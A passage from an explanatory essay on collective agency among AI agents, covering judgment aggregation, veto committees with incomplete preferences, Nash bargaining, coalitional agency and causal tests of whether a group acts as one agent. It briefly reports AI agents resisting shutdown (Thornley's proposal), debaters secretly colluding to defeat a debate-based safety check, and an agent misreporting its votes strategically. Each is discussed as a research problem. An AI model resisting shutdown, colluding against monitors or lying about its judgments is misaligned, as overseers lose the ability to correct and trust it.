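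Mongin considers a narrower rule, under which unanimity counts only if the members agree in both their probability rankings and their utility rankings. This avoids the impossibility, but he rejects it too, because even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose one in ten balls in an urn is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white says 0.1, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both report 0.1, any weighted average of their reports is also 0.1. But a listener who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white, so the probability is 1.

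The mistake disappears if the two people hear each other's estimates, since each can then draw the same conclusion as the listener. Mongin relates this to Robert Aumann's theorem that agents who start from the same probabilities cannot end up with different ones if their final estimates are common knowledge. Copies of one model may start from nearly the same probabilities. When they disagree because they have seen different files or test results, it makes sense to pool that evidence. Averaging their conclusions can lose information, as in the urn example, and Critch's policy would lead the group to neglect a copy's task because that copy lacked information.

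An older approach, which Mongin calls the ex post school, applies unanimity only to outcomes whose consequences are certain. The group can then derive its utility from its members' utilities and form its beliefs separately. Mongin objects that this approach doesn't specify where the beliefs should come from. A developer with access to all the agents' evidence can supply them fairly easily.

Mongin also extends the objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and bring convenience. One group wants the first effect and dislikes the second, and the other group has the opposite preferences. Each thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other, so both support building the bridge. Mongin thinks this agreement shouldn't count either. The argument is less convincing here, because neither group is mistaken, so more information wouldn't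 change what they want. It would also give no weight to many ordinary compromises, in which each side accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants.

### Voting on connected questions

Groups of agents often have to answer questions with yes or no instead of a probability. Suppose agents A, B and C vote on whether the tests pass and whether a change is authorised. All three accept the rule that they should deploy the change if and only if both are true.

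| | Tests pass | Change is authorised | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but by majority vote the group accepts both conditions for deploying and still decides against it. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts, where judges may find by majority that a contract was valid and that the defendant breached it, but vote that the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

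They prove that it isn't peculiar to majority voting. A set of judgments is complete if it includes either the proposition or its negation for every question, consistent if it never includes both, and deductively closed if it includes everything on the agenda that follows from it. The agenda must contain at least two separate propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction. List and Pettit place three conditions on the voting procedure:

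- *Universal domain*: it accepts any combination of votes in which each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: it gives the same result if members swap their sets of judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer to each question depends only on the votes on that question, and in the same way for every question.

No procedure that meets all three conditions always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

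The votes in the table show why. "Tests pass", "change is authorised" and "don't deploy" each have exactly two supporters, so under anonymity and systematicity the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts the rule for deploying. If it rejects them, by completeness it must accept that the tests fail, that nobody has authorised the change, and that it should deploy anyway. List and Pettit construct similar votes for groups of every size from two upwards.

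### Ways round the theorem

List and Pettit describe six ways to avoid this problem, each of which drops one of the conditions or one of the requirements on the result. The first is to restrict the votes that can occur. If an odd number of agents can be ordered so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no, the majority always agrees with the agent in the middle, so the majority views are consistent. A, B and C cannot be ordered this way, but if C looked at the test results again and changed its mind, all three majorities would be in favour. Discussion may produce this kind of convergence, but is not guaranteed to.

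Giving up anonymity means letting one agent decide, at least when the majority votes are inconsistent. Giving up systematicity usually means voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion. In the example, the group would then deploy the change. It could instead treat the vote on deploying as final, but would then have to reject a premise that a majority accepts.

Voting on the premises can give B a reason to lie. B believes that nobody has authorised the change and doesn't want to deploy it. If B also votes that the tests fail, which it doesn't believe, the premise that they pass loses its majority and the deployment stops.

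The group can also leave some questions undecided. With k questions, its judgments are always consistent if it accepts a proposition only when more than (k - 1)/k of the members support it. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts all of them, and that member's own judgments are consistent. With three questions, more than two thirds must agree, so A, B and C would have to be unanimous, and in the example they would decide nothing. With ten questions, more than 90 per cent would have to agree.

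A high threshold doesn't guarantee broad support for what the group does. Suppose 45 agents vote on the same three questions, so a proposition needs 31 votes. If 31 agents say that the tests pass and 31 say that the change is authorised, as few as 17 may accept both. If the group acts on what follows from its judgments, it would then deploy the change even though 28 of its 45 members oppose doing so.

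The last two options are to tolerate contradictions or to ignore what follows from the group's judgments. List and Pettit regard both as too irrational to guide action.

Majority votes on the premises can even contradict a conclusion that every agent shares. Suppose deployment also requires a third condition, a working way to undo the change, and each of the three agents thinks a different condition fails. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so voting on the premises leads to deployment, although all three agents oppose it. List and Pettit give an example with the same pattern, in which three employees consider three conditions for giving up a pay rise.

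Their opposition is another case of agreement for different reasons, since each agent objects to a fault that the other two deny. Mongin (2008) weakens the requirement to settle each question on its own votes and proves that a dictator still results if the group must also accept whatever all its members accept. He attributes this result to the unanimity requirement and compares it to spurious unanimity.

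It still isn't safe to ignore a unanimous objection. If each agent is usually right about each condition, the two-to-one majorities are some evidence that all three conditions hold. But if a bad deployment would do far more harm than a delay, even one credible report of a fault may be reason enough to wait. The developer has to choose a procedure according to how harmful each mistake would be, which can't be worked out from the logic of voting.

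A group can face the dilemma even if it votes on the questions at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Its earlier promises limit what it can consistently say, whatever its members would now prefer. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with declared purposes will face such conflicts and has to impose consistency as a group. He regards groups that do so as agents in their own right, though we have to observe a particular group to tell whether it behaves like one. Three agents that accept "tests pass" on Monday and "change is authorised" on Tuesday would need a record of both votes, and a rule for using it, to avoid contradicting themselves on Wednesday.

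## What if a coalition has no single utility function?

Members that can't agree on weights or a voting procedure may still agree to make only changes that they all accept. Such a group can act coherently without ranking all its options.

### A committee with two vetoes

Suppose agents A and B share the test server without C and keep a rota of who maintains it. Either can veto a change to the rota. The table adds 1 to each of the server's two-agent payoffs, which doesn't change any choice.

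| Outcome | Who maintains | Utility to A | Utility to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | neither | 1 | 1 |
| y | only B | 3 | 0 |
| z | both | 2 | 2 |

The committee moves from x to z because both members gain. It refuses to move from x to y because B would lose 1. If the rota starts at y, the committee refuses to move to z because A would drop from 3 to 2.

No utility function fits these choices. Suppose the committee had one, u, and changed the rota exactly when the proposed outcome had a higher u than the current one. Moving from x to z requires u(z) > u(x). Staying at y when offered z requires u(y) ≥ u(z). Then u(y) > u(x), so the committee would have accepted y when it was at x, but it refused.

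If y improves to 3.1 for A and 0.1 for B, the committee at x still refuses it. An agent that found x and y equally good would switch for any small bonus, so the committee does not rank them as equal. Decision theorists call preferences with such gaps incomplete.

The veto rule also needs a starting point. If A and B are setting up a new server and must choose between y and z, their vetoes don't determine the choice. An observer who sees one committee stay at y and another stay at z might conclude that they have different goals, when only their starting points differ.

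### Why the committee avoids sure losses

The usual argument for utility functions is that an agent without one can lose resources for nothing. If it would pay to swap x for y, y for z and z for x, it can end up where it started with less money. John Wentworth, in *Why Subagents?* (2019), argues that incomplete preferences don't expose an agent to such losses. A veto committee accepts a change only if no member loses by it, so no series of accepted changes can leave a member worse off than at the start.

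Wentworth also argues the converse, that if there are finitely many outcomes and the preferences contain no cycles, some committee of utility maximisers with vetoes would make the same choices. The construction places each outcome in a space with one dimension per member, so that the system prefers one outcome to another exactly when the first is higher on every dimension. The rota needs two dimensions. But a single program with gaps in its preferences could make the same choices as A and B, so the good fit of a two-member model is not evidence that there are two members.

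Wentworth's main example of such a system is a financial market. Its traders leave no easy profits, yet the market's response to an offer depends on how wealth is distributed among them, which depends on past trades. Two markets with the same prices can therefore behave differently. The traders will not redistribute their wealth just to make the market's choices consistent with one utility function. His argument doesn't cover uncertainty, and he leaves that as an open problem.

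### Gains the vetoes leave behind

Wentworth later changed his mind. In a conversation retold in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Nate Soares had argued that the members would make contracts with each other. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell use the example of two people who have to share a pizza to argue the same point, since a committee that never accepts a loss can still miss gains.

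For example, suppose the rota is equally likely to start at x or y, and the committee gets one proposal, to move to y if the rota is at x or to z if it is at y. B vetoes the move from x to y and A vetoes the move from y to z, so A's expected utility is 2 and B's is 0.5. Now suppose they sign a contract beforehand in which each gives up that veto. The rota then ends at y or z with equal probability, which raises A's expected utility to 2.5 and B's to 1. Both gain because the contract replaces the chance of x with an equal chance of z and leaves the chance of y unchanged.

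The exchange has to balance for both members to gain. If the rota starts at x only a quarter of the time, the same contract lowers A's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25, because A has to yield too often. They can fix this with a random draw when they sign, so that B always gives up its veto but A gives up its own only with probability 1/3. The chance of y then stays at 3/4, the remaining 1/4 moves from x to z, and each member's expected utility rises by 0.25.

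If both give up their vetoes, the committee ranks z above y and y above x. A utility function can represent that ranking, as can the weighted sum from Harsanyi's theorem, which with equal weights gives z, y and x values of 4, 3 and 2. If A keeps its veto, the committee prefers both y and z to x but leaves y and z unranked, which a utility function can represent as a tie. Wentworth and Lorell claim that members can gain from such a contract whenever the group prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. If no three options fit that pattern, the group already acts as a single maximiser. They add that if a market lacks a utility function, someone could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts.

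The contract has to be binding, because A loses 1 by honouring it once the rota is at y. A and B also have to agree on how likely each proposal is, or they may not find odds that suit both. *Why Not Subagents?* also acknowledges that it is odd for members to look only one step ahead when they vote but plan further ahead when they sign. That makes sense if a designer or a training process sets their preferences in advance. The post presents the argument as an intuitive sketch that someone else should make rigorous.

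### Can planning replace the contract?

Wentworth returned to the subject because Elliott Thornley had proposed giving AI agents incomplete preferences so that they would not resist being shut down. If such agents tend to complete their preferences, the proposal may not work. Thornley replied in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* that the missed gains come from looking only one step ahead.

Suppose the rota is at x and the committee knows it can reach z only by first moving to y. Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, lets an agent choose freely between options it doesn't rank, but forbids any plan that it ranks below another available plan. The committee ranks staying at x below ending at z, so it moves to y. It may then stop there or go on to z, and its preferences still have gaps.

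Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which offers will come next. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future offer as part of a lottery. An agent that foresees the gain can plan for it, while one that doesn't won't know it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. He conceded that a designer who foresees more than the agent might still complete the agent's preferences, but argued that the designer could also choose not to.

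Another commenter wanted to count staying at x as a mistake whenever the first step might lead to something better and could never lead to something the group ranks lower. That standard is too strict, as the rota example shows. Suppose that once the rota has moved to y, the committee has a chance q of being offered z, and A has promised to accept it. Staying at x is worth 1 to B and the first step is worth an expected 2q, so B gains only if q is above 1/2. At q = 0.1, B would give up a certain 1 for an expected 0.2. The commenter's standard would still require the committee to take the step, because z is better than x and the group has no preference between y and x.

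Sami Petersen formalizes the reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). An agent following his rule considers the plans that are acceptable now and excludes any that were strictly worse than another of them at an earlier stage. He proves that this agent neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains, even under uncertainty.

Petersen also asks whether a long series of choices would fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. A mule that can't rank hay against water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay all along. When the agent is unaware of some of its future choices, gaps can close only if new options appear. He proves a limit on how many gaps can close this way.

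These results answer the claim that incomplete preferences are wasteful, but they treat the group as one decision-maker and so leave out the risk to individual members. At y, both the Caprice Rule and Petersen's rule allow the committee to stop, because the group doesn't rank y below anything else. If it stops there, B has 0 instead of the 1 it started with. B therefore has reason to veto the first step unless A is bound to take the second, even if the plan is faultless for the group as a whole.

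### Bargaining by multiplying gains

Vetoes rule out changes that hurt a member, but they may leave several acceptable outcomes. Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, usually selects one. Each member has a fallback, which is the utility it gets if they fail to agree. Among the outcomes that give every member at least its fallback, the solution maximises

(A's utility - A's fallback) × (B's utility - B's fallback)

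With x as the fallback, z scores 1 × 1 = 1 and x scores 0. Outcome y is excluded because it gives B less than the fallback does. The members can also agree on a lottery, but here no lottery scores higher than z.

Unlike a weighted sum, the product doesn't need a common scale. Multiplying B's utilities and fallback by ten would multiply every score by ten, so the ranking wouldn't change. The product also favours even gains, since gains of 2 and 2 score 4, while 3 and 1 score 3.

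Scott Garrabrant's geometric rationality, which *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* rebuilds from simpler parts, uses the product to rank any two lotteries. Each lottery's score is the geometric average of the members' expected utilities. For two members with equal weight, that is the square root of the product of their expected utilities. The ranking is the same as Nash's if each member's fallback is worth 0.

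Such a ranking breaks the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. Under that axiom, a preference between two options should hold when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. In Garrabrant's example, a couple has to move. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob may get a job in California that he would much prefer to either. The utilities below are made up to match the story and assume an 80 per cent chance that he gets the job.

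| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 19.68 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

If the job is not possible, the couple choose Boston. If it is possible, they choose Atlanta as the alternative, because Bob already does well in the more likely case and it is fairer to give Alice her preferred city in the other. No weighted sum could reverse the ranking like this, because California would add the same amount to both plans.

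The product satisfies a similarly named axiom in Nash's theory, independence of irrelevant alternatives. This axiom requires only that removing an option the members wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice.

By breaking the independence axiom, the couple could become exploitable if they recalculate when the job falls through. Boston would then score 6 and Atlanta 4, so they would pay to change their plan. Garrabrant argues that they should keep to the plan they would have made at the start, so that nobody can charge them for switching. *On The Independence Axiom* similarly argues that dropping the axiom need not lead to exploitation. But once Bob knows that there is no job, keeping to the plan leaves him 2 points worse off than switching, so two agents with different principals would need some way to enforce it.

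Critics suggested that Bob could instead insure Alice by paying her if they end up in Boston. That could be better for both, but Garrabrant assumes that the couple have no efficient way to compensate each other. Another suggestion was to include the failed job offer in the description of the outcome, so that the couple could have an ordinary utility function that favours Atlanta only after a failed offer. This formally restores expected utility. But anyone using the function to predict the couple's choices would still need to know how well each of them might have done, much as an observer of Critch's machine needs to know what each party forecast.

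### Ngo's coalitional agency

Richard Ngo wants to make bargaining of this kind part of the definition of an agent. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he describes a single agent whose goals behave like members of a coalition. The goals protect themselves and bargain with another goal, which is to make the whole set simpler and more systematic. External incentives affect their bargaining positions but don't determine the result. A goal that gained influence early might keep it even after others become much more sophisticated. Ngo hopes the same description will fit people, companies and countries, and gives the example of the American states, which joined a union but kept some of their rights.

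No court can enforce agreements among goals. Ngo suggests that an agent might keep its past commitments because, if it broke them, its future self would have no reason to keep the ones it makes now. He considers it an open question whether such a stable habit exists.

Ngo later applied the idea to separate agents that form a coalition. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. As in the rain example, a merged agent with fixed weights would never strictly prefer to share the cake, and with equal weights a tiny incentive could sway it. Alice and Bob would also have reason to lie about their utilities before merging. Ngo proposes that they instead bargain over decision procedures and choose one that each member does best by following. His example is "I cut, you choose", though it doesn't quite qualify, because a cutter who knows the other's tastes can gain by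 cutting unevenly.

For larger agents, he suggests combining three mechanisms. A prediction market would form the agent's beliefs, with members profiting from accurate forecasts. Members would bid in auctions for the right to carry out their plans. To set the agent's values, members would vote for their favourite options, and each option would win with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

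Much of the formal content comes from earlier work. Nash bargaining has an exact definition, and Critch proved his result about shifting weight to the better forecaster, which Ngo cites as support for prediction markets. Ngo's own hypothesis, which he does not prove, is that bargaining over procedures would often lead to something like his combination of markets, auctions and votes. He defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals, which leaves open how many subagents a system contains. He calls the work vague and tentative, and lists finding axioms for it as one of the next steps.

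One of several objections raised in the discussions was that the cake example makes a weighted sum look worse than it is. If the cost of making cake for each person varies, both people might accept a merged agent that always serves whoever is cheaper to serve, since each could expect more cake overall. Ngo replied that both would have reason to misreport their costs, and that whoever then got no cake would want to leave.

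A related objection was that sensible agents would agree on a Pareto-optimal outcome, which some weighted sum of their utilities always selects, with a coin toss to break ties if necessary. Ngo accepts this for an ideal merger. But if the only way to build a fully consistent agent is to put one member in charge, the other may prefer a less efficient arrangement in which it keeps some power. Another participant proposed that the two agents jointly build a successor and inspect its code. Ngo thinks this works only if the agents' goals are written explicitly in their code, which isn't the case for neural networks.

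Another critic questioned whether coalitions are fundamental to agency, since a chess program can pursue a goal without any bargaining inside it. The critic argued that the members of a well-run coalition end up working like parts of one machine. They might also pick a leader at random, and the coalition would then act as a single maximiser. Ngo replied that his account is meant for agents that have to keep forming new concepts, and that a random leader would be very inefficient.

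The rota example supports his last point. A's favourite outcome gives A 3 and B 0, and B's favourite, in which only A maintains the server, gives the reverse. Choosing the leader at random is therefore worth an average of 1.5 to each, compared with 2 each if both maintain it. But if Alice and Bob value cake in proportion to its size, a coin toss for the whole cake is worth as much to each as half of it. Choosing a leader at random is wasteful only when a better compromise is available to the members.

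### When one member's fallback improves

The models differ most clearly when one member can do better on its own. Suppose A's principal offers it a private test machine that A can use only if it fails to reach an agreement with B. This raises A's fallback from 1 to 2.2, while B's stays at 1. The value of each agreed outcome doesn't change.

| Model | Choice when A's fallback is 1 | Choice when A's fallback is 2.2 |
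|---|---|---|
| Veto committee, no lotteries | z | no agreement, because A vetoes z |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | z | z |
| Nash bargaining | z | a lottery with a 35% chance of y and a 65% chance of z |

Under the weighted sum, the coalition keeps z because z's total, 4, is still more than the 3.2 the members would get without an agreement. But A receives only 2, so it will leave if it can. A contract like Wentworth and Lorell's also stays the same if A and B signed it before the offer and can enforce it. If they haven't signed yet, A can ask for better terms, but the argument doesn't determine how much better.

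Nash bargaining gives A an expected utility of 2.35 and B one of 1.3. A smaller improvement in A's fallback can leave the solution at z, which remains the best choice until the fallback passes 1.5. If the fallback is above 2.5, no agreement satisfies both A and B. A veto committee that could consider lotteries would accept any mixture with a 20 to 50 per cent chance of y, so the result would depend on which mixture somebody proposed first. Garrabrant's geometric average responds to the new fallback only if the modeller resets A's zero point to match it. With the original utilities, it still selects z.

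Ngo's account implies that A should gain influence, because outside opportunities strengthen its bargaining position. But it also allows earlier commitments to hold after circumstances change, in which case A might gain nothing. Without a rule for how strongly those commitments bind, the account is consistent with either result.

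## How can one test whether a group behaves as a single agent?

Anyone who claims that a group acts as one agent should first say what evidence would show the claim to be false, because otherwise it could be made to fit any result. Philosophers have mostly looked for purposes and beliefs that belong to the group itself. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond ask whether a model with a single agent predicts what the group does, especially after someone has changed part of the system.

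### Purposes and beliefs at group level

The philosopher Christian List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) pairs this definition with a more sceptical view that groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) notes that philosophical accounts generally require much more than coordination for a group to count as an agent.

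Pettit (2023) argues in *Five elements of group agency* that, to be an agent, a group of people must also pursue its goals flexibly, in varied circumstances. He imagines people on a beach who see a child in danger and form a chain into the water. They act together, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. One could only guess what plan these particular people would have thought of. A company has procedures for making plans, so its response to a new situation is usually determined, even if some of its staff have changed.

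The members must also knowingly go along with the group, though not necessarily willingly, since someone may take a job only to avoid starving. They go along with a voice, meaning a person or procedure whose statements settle what the group wants and believes. The voice could be a single spokesperson, but Pettit points out that such a group may be no more than one individual with many helpers. Majority voting is unsuitable because majority decisions can contradict each other, as they did when A, B and C voted on deploying a change.

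Pettit's remedy is a straw vote, in which the members vote on a question, check the result against the group's earlier votes and, if there is a conflict, decide which vote to give up. A, B and C would accept that the tests pass and that the change is authorised, find that their vote against deployment contradicts this, and have to reverse one of the three votes. Whichever they reverse, the group then holds a view that most members voted against.

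A group with a voice can also commit itself. A person who fails to act on a stated intention can claim to have misjudged their own mind or to have changed it. A group can't claim to have misjudged its mind, because what its voice says determines what it intends, and by making a pledge it gives up the excuse of having changed its mind. Pettit's earlier chapter, *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014), argues that in practice only a group's dealings with others can establish that it is an agent.

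For AI agents, these criteria suggest searching the logs for a procedure that settles questions, contradictions that the group noticed and repaired, and promises it kept after some members were replaced. But Pettit is writing about people, and AI agents might be more like ants. He accepts that an ant colony can act as a single agent even though no ant knowingly goes along with anything.

Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, uses a different criterion: a group is an agent if its own processes produce and sustain it, so that it would run down if any of them stopped. Companies and universities qualify, while reading groups and groups of friends do not. The three agents on the test server probably don't qualify, since they keep the server running but depend on a firm to start and pay for them. Lewis-Martin also insists that agents are agents whether or not an observer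 judges them so, a requirement that the behavioural test drops.

### A test based on prediction

Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as a collective agent if one can successfully predict its joint actions by assuming that they are rational and directed at a goal. They don't claim that this is all there is to agency. The test has four steps:

1. *Describe the detailed system as a causal game.* This is a diagram of the agents' decisions, the chance events and the utilities, with arrows for what affects what. Each variable also has a mechanism, which is the rule that determines its value. On the test server, one variable is whether A maintains, and its mechanism is A's policy. The rule that turns maintenance into payoffs is another mechanism.
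2. *Find the agents.* A mechanism is an agent with a certain utility function if it responds rationally to every possible setting of the other mechanisms. In most of the paper, "rationally" means with a best response, the policy that gives the highest expected utility when everything else stays as it is.
3. *Propose a simpler model and a map to it.* The map specifies which detailed variables each simple variable stands for, how their values translate, and how changes to the mechanisms translate. For the server, three choices between maintaining and skipping might become one choice among eight plans.
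4. *Intervene and compare.* Suppose the cost of maintenance goes up. One can work out the result in the detailed model and then translate it, or translate the change and work out the result in the simple model. Both routes must give the same probabilities.

The two models must agree when nobody intervenes and under every intervention that the map covers. If they do, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. If the simple model's single decision-maker also responds rationally to some utility function, the group is a collective agent with that utility. The abstraction is strong if every possible intervention on the simple model corresponds to some intervention on the detailed one.

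The test needs interventions because very different systems can behave alike until something changes. Three agents that always maintain the server look like a single maximiser of the total payoff, but three scripts that can only maintain the server look the same.

Pettit's question about the life raft is also about an intervention, but he requires something in the group's organisation to determine the answer. Jørgensen and colleagues require only that the one-agent model predicts the answer correctly. If the people on the beach would have found the best rescue plan in every situation, they would pass this test even if they had no procedure for making plans. A company with elaborate procedures would fail it if its decisions were erratic.

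### Ruling out trivial agents

Everything is an agent in a trivial sense, because a constant utility function fits any behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, so reacting to events isn't enough. Pettit gives the example of a sunflower, which turns to follow the sun but nobody would call an agent. The sunflower would also be trivial by this definition if its rule for turning stayed the same whatever else changed.

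The paper's Proposition 16 can also rule out a collective agent. If every part of a group follows a fixed rule, the group can't be a non-trivial agent in any simpler model that is a strong abstraction and keeps all the parts' different inputs distinct. In such a model, three scripts that maintain the server every Monday, whatever the cost or benefit, can't together form an agent that weighs costs and benefits.

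Without the condition about inputs, one could mistake a change in inputs for a change in policy. Suppose a script maintains the server only when the server is slow, and the simple model records both "slow" and "fast" as "running". If a change in workload makes the server slow more often, the script will maintain a "running" server more often. Its policy will seem to have changed, although its rule is the same.

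Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could help check safety methods such as debate, in which two AI models argue against each other. The method may fail if the debaters secretly work together. But debaters are supposed to adapt to each other, so a result about fixed rules gives little reassurance.

It may be unclear whether a rule is fixed. For example, a language model's parameters usually stay the same while people use it. If a modeller treats the payoffs in the prompt as an input, the model has one fixed rule for turning prompts into actions, and the proposition applies. If the modeller treats the payoffs as a separate mechanism that the model responds to, the model's policy changes with them, and the proposition doesn't apply.

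### The actor and the critic

Many reinforcement-learning systems combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility depends on how accurate that prediction is. The pair behaves as if it maximises the reward, although neither component does so individually.

For example, suppose a reward arrives with probability 0.9 in a good state and 0.2 in a bad one. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability 0.8, and action 0 does so with probability 0.3. An accurate critic predicts

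action 1: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

action 0: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

so the actor takes action 1. Now let someone swap the rewards of the two states. The predictions become 0.34 and 0.69, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximised expected reward would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any values of these probabilities, so a model with one reward-maximising agent and no critic is a strong abstraction of the pair.

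The result resolves a puzzle about incentives. A standard method for reading incentives from causal diagrams suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has a reason to influence the state of the world. Someone who checked them one at a time might conclude that the system was safe in this respect. In the one-agent model, the incentive is obvious because the state determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues proposed this model in 2023 but gave no argument for it.

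The proof assumes that the critic predicts correctly for both actions, including the one the actor doesn't take. A critic that learns only from the actions the actor takes may not meet this assumption. Suppose that, before the swap, it wrongly predicts 0.3 for action 1. The actor then takes action 0, so the critic's error is never corrected, and neither the actor nor the critic can do better by changing alone. The pair gets 0.41 when it could get 0.76, so it no longer behaves like a reward maximiser.

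The one-agent model also has no variable for the critic. It predicts how the pair responds to changes in the states and rewards, but not what happens if someone replaces the critic with a faulty one. An engineer who wants to repair or disable the system needs the detailed model.

### Why a shared goal isn't enough

Two agents with exactly the same goal can fail the test, even though the actor and the critic pass it with different goals. In the paper's example, a version of the Hi-Lo game, agents that choose best responses can get stuck at the worse match. A single agent that controlled both actions would always choose the better one, so modelling the pair as one agent gives a different prediction from modelling them as two.

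The verdict changes if the agents reason differently. A *first mover* chooses assuming that the other agent will adapt to its choice. Two first movers with accurate beliefs about each other both choose the better option, as a single agent would. This is close to team reasoning, since each agent in effect looks for the best pair of actions. It works less well when both matches are equally good, because the agents could choose different options, each expecting the other to follow. A single agent would never do this.

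### Countries as agents

A group may also resemble a single agent without matching it exactly. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country's citizens vote on how much it pollutes. A citizen's utility has the form

a × own country's pollution - b × (own country's pollution)² - d × (world pollution)²

where a, b and d vary from person to person. An intervention, such as a tax or a campaign, lowers a by different amounts for different citizens. In the detailed model, every citizen of every country is a player. In the simple model, each country is one player with a utility of the same form and its own values A, B and D.

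The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' goals, then tested it on 500 new ones. They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random-dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for the country.

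| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error when countries are agents | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

The errors are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that would occur without intervention. For the random dictator, it uses the average over many draws.

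Under VCG, the one-agent model is exact in principle because the citizens' utilities add up to a function of the same form. The error of 0.062 therefore comes only from fitting, and the result shows that the method works where the right answer is clear. The error of 0.142 for median voting is more interesting because the one-agent model isn't guaranteed to be exact there.

A dictatorship can be a collective agent by this test, even though the random dictator scores poorly. Someone with a clear goal makes each decision, but that person is drawn at random each time, and a single number can't predict the draw. If the same citizen always decided, the one-agent model would be exact, because that citizen's utility already has the right form. The country would then pass the test, though Pettit might see only an individual with a country at their disposal.

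The two low errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because the map is so flexible. In the simple model, each country's pollution is

A/(2B) - (D/B) × world pollution

Whatever the five pollution levels are, some set of values for A/B reproduces them exactly. With enough training, a network could therefore make almost any predictable voting rule fit, even one that raised pollution whenever citizens wanted less of it. The simulation shows that a network can learn how preferences affect pollution and that its predictions hold for new interventions of the same kind. To show that treating countries as rational agents helped, the researchers would have had to compare their model with a network that predicted pollution directly.

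A stricter test would assume that each country's A/B depends only on its own citizens' preferences. The data could then contradict the prediction that a tax in one country affects another country only through world pollution, and in a fixed proportion, D/B.

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. They discuss how to apply the test to language-model agents, for example to check whether agents that share a memory or environment have developed a common goal, but they report no experiments on language-model agents. They also warn that their models describe equilibria and leave out learning, during which agents may cycle without settling.

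### Joint options and joint responsibility

A modeller who treats a group as one agent has to specify that agent's options. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides a notation for this, the Cartesian frame, which is a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each state of its environment, and the outcome in each cell. A's frame for the test server has two rows, maintain and skip, and four columns, one for each combination of choices by B and C. The team's frame has eight rows, one for each joint plan, and a single column.

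A is a *multiplicative subagent* of the team, because the team's options are all the combinations of its members' options. An *additive subagent* faces the same environment but has fewer options. If the team commits to plans in which at least two agents maintain, it keeps only four of the eight rows and becomes an additive subagent of the original team. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every relation between an agent and a subagent can be broken down into one step of each kind.

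The number of options also depends on how much detail the outcomes include. If they record only how many agents maintain the server, plans with the same number of maintainers have the same outcome and count as one option. The team's eight rows then become four.

This notation lets a theorist apply the same standard of rationality to a group and to its members. But the paper leaves probabilities to later work and discusses utility only briefly. A frame therefore shows what the three agents could do if they acted as one, not whether they actually act as one.

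Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, analyzes who brought about a particular result. In his logic, one agent successfully assists another if it ensures that the other will succeed if it tries, and the other does try. A group brings about an outcome if the right network of successful assistance connects all its members. For example, when three agents lift a piano, each helps the other two. They needn't know that they have a collective goal.

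This standard suits questions of responsibility, such as who should answer for a crime that no gang member committed alone. The people on the beach could count as a group agent by this standard because they helped one another save the child, regardless of what they would have done on a cliff.

### The test server under intervention

Suppose A, B and C each have a group weight w of 0.6 and make their own decisions. By Pettit's criteria, they are not a group agent, since they have no spokesperson and no procedure for settling what the group wants. A modeller may still be able to treat them as a single agent under the causal test.

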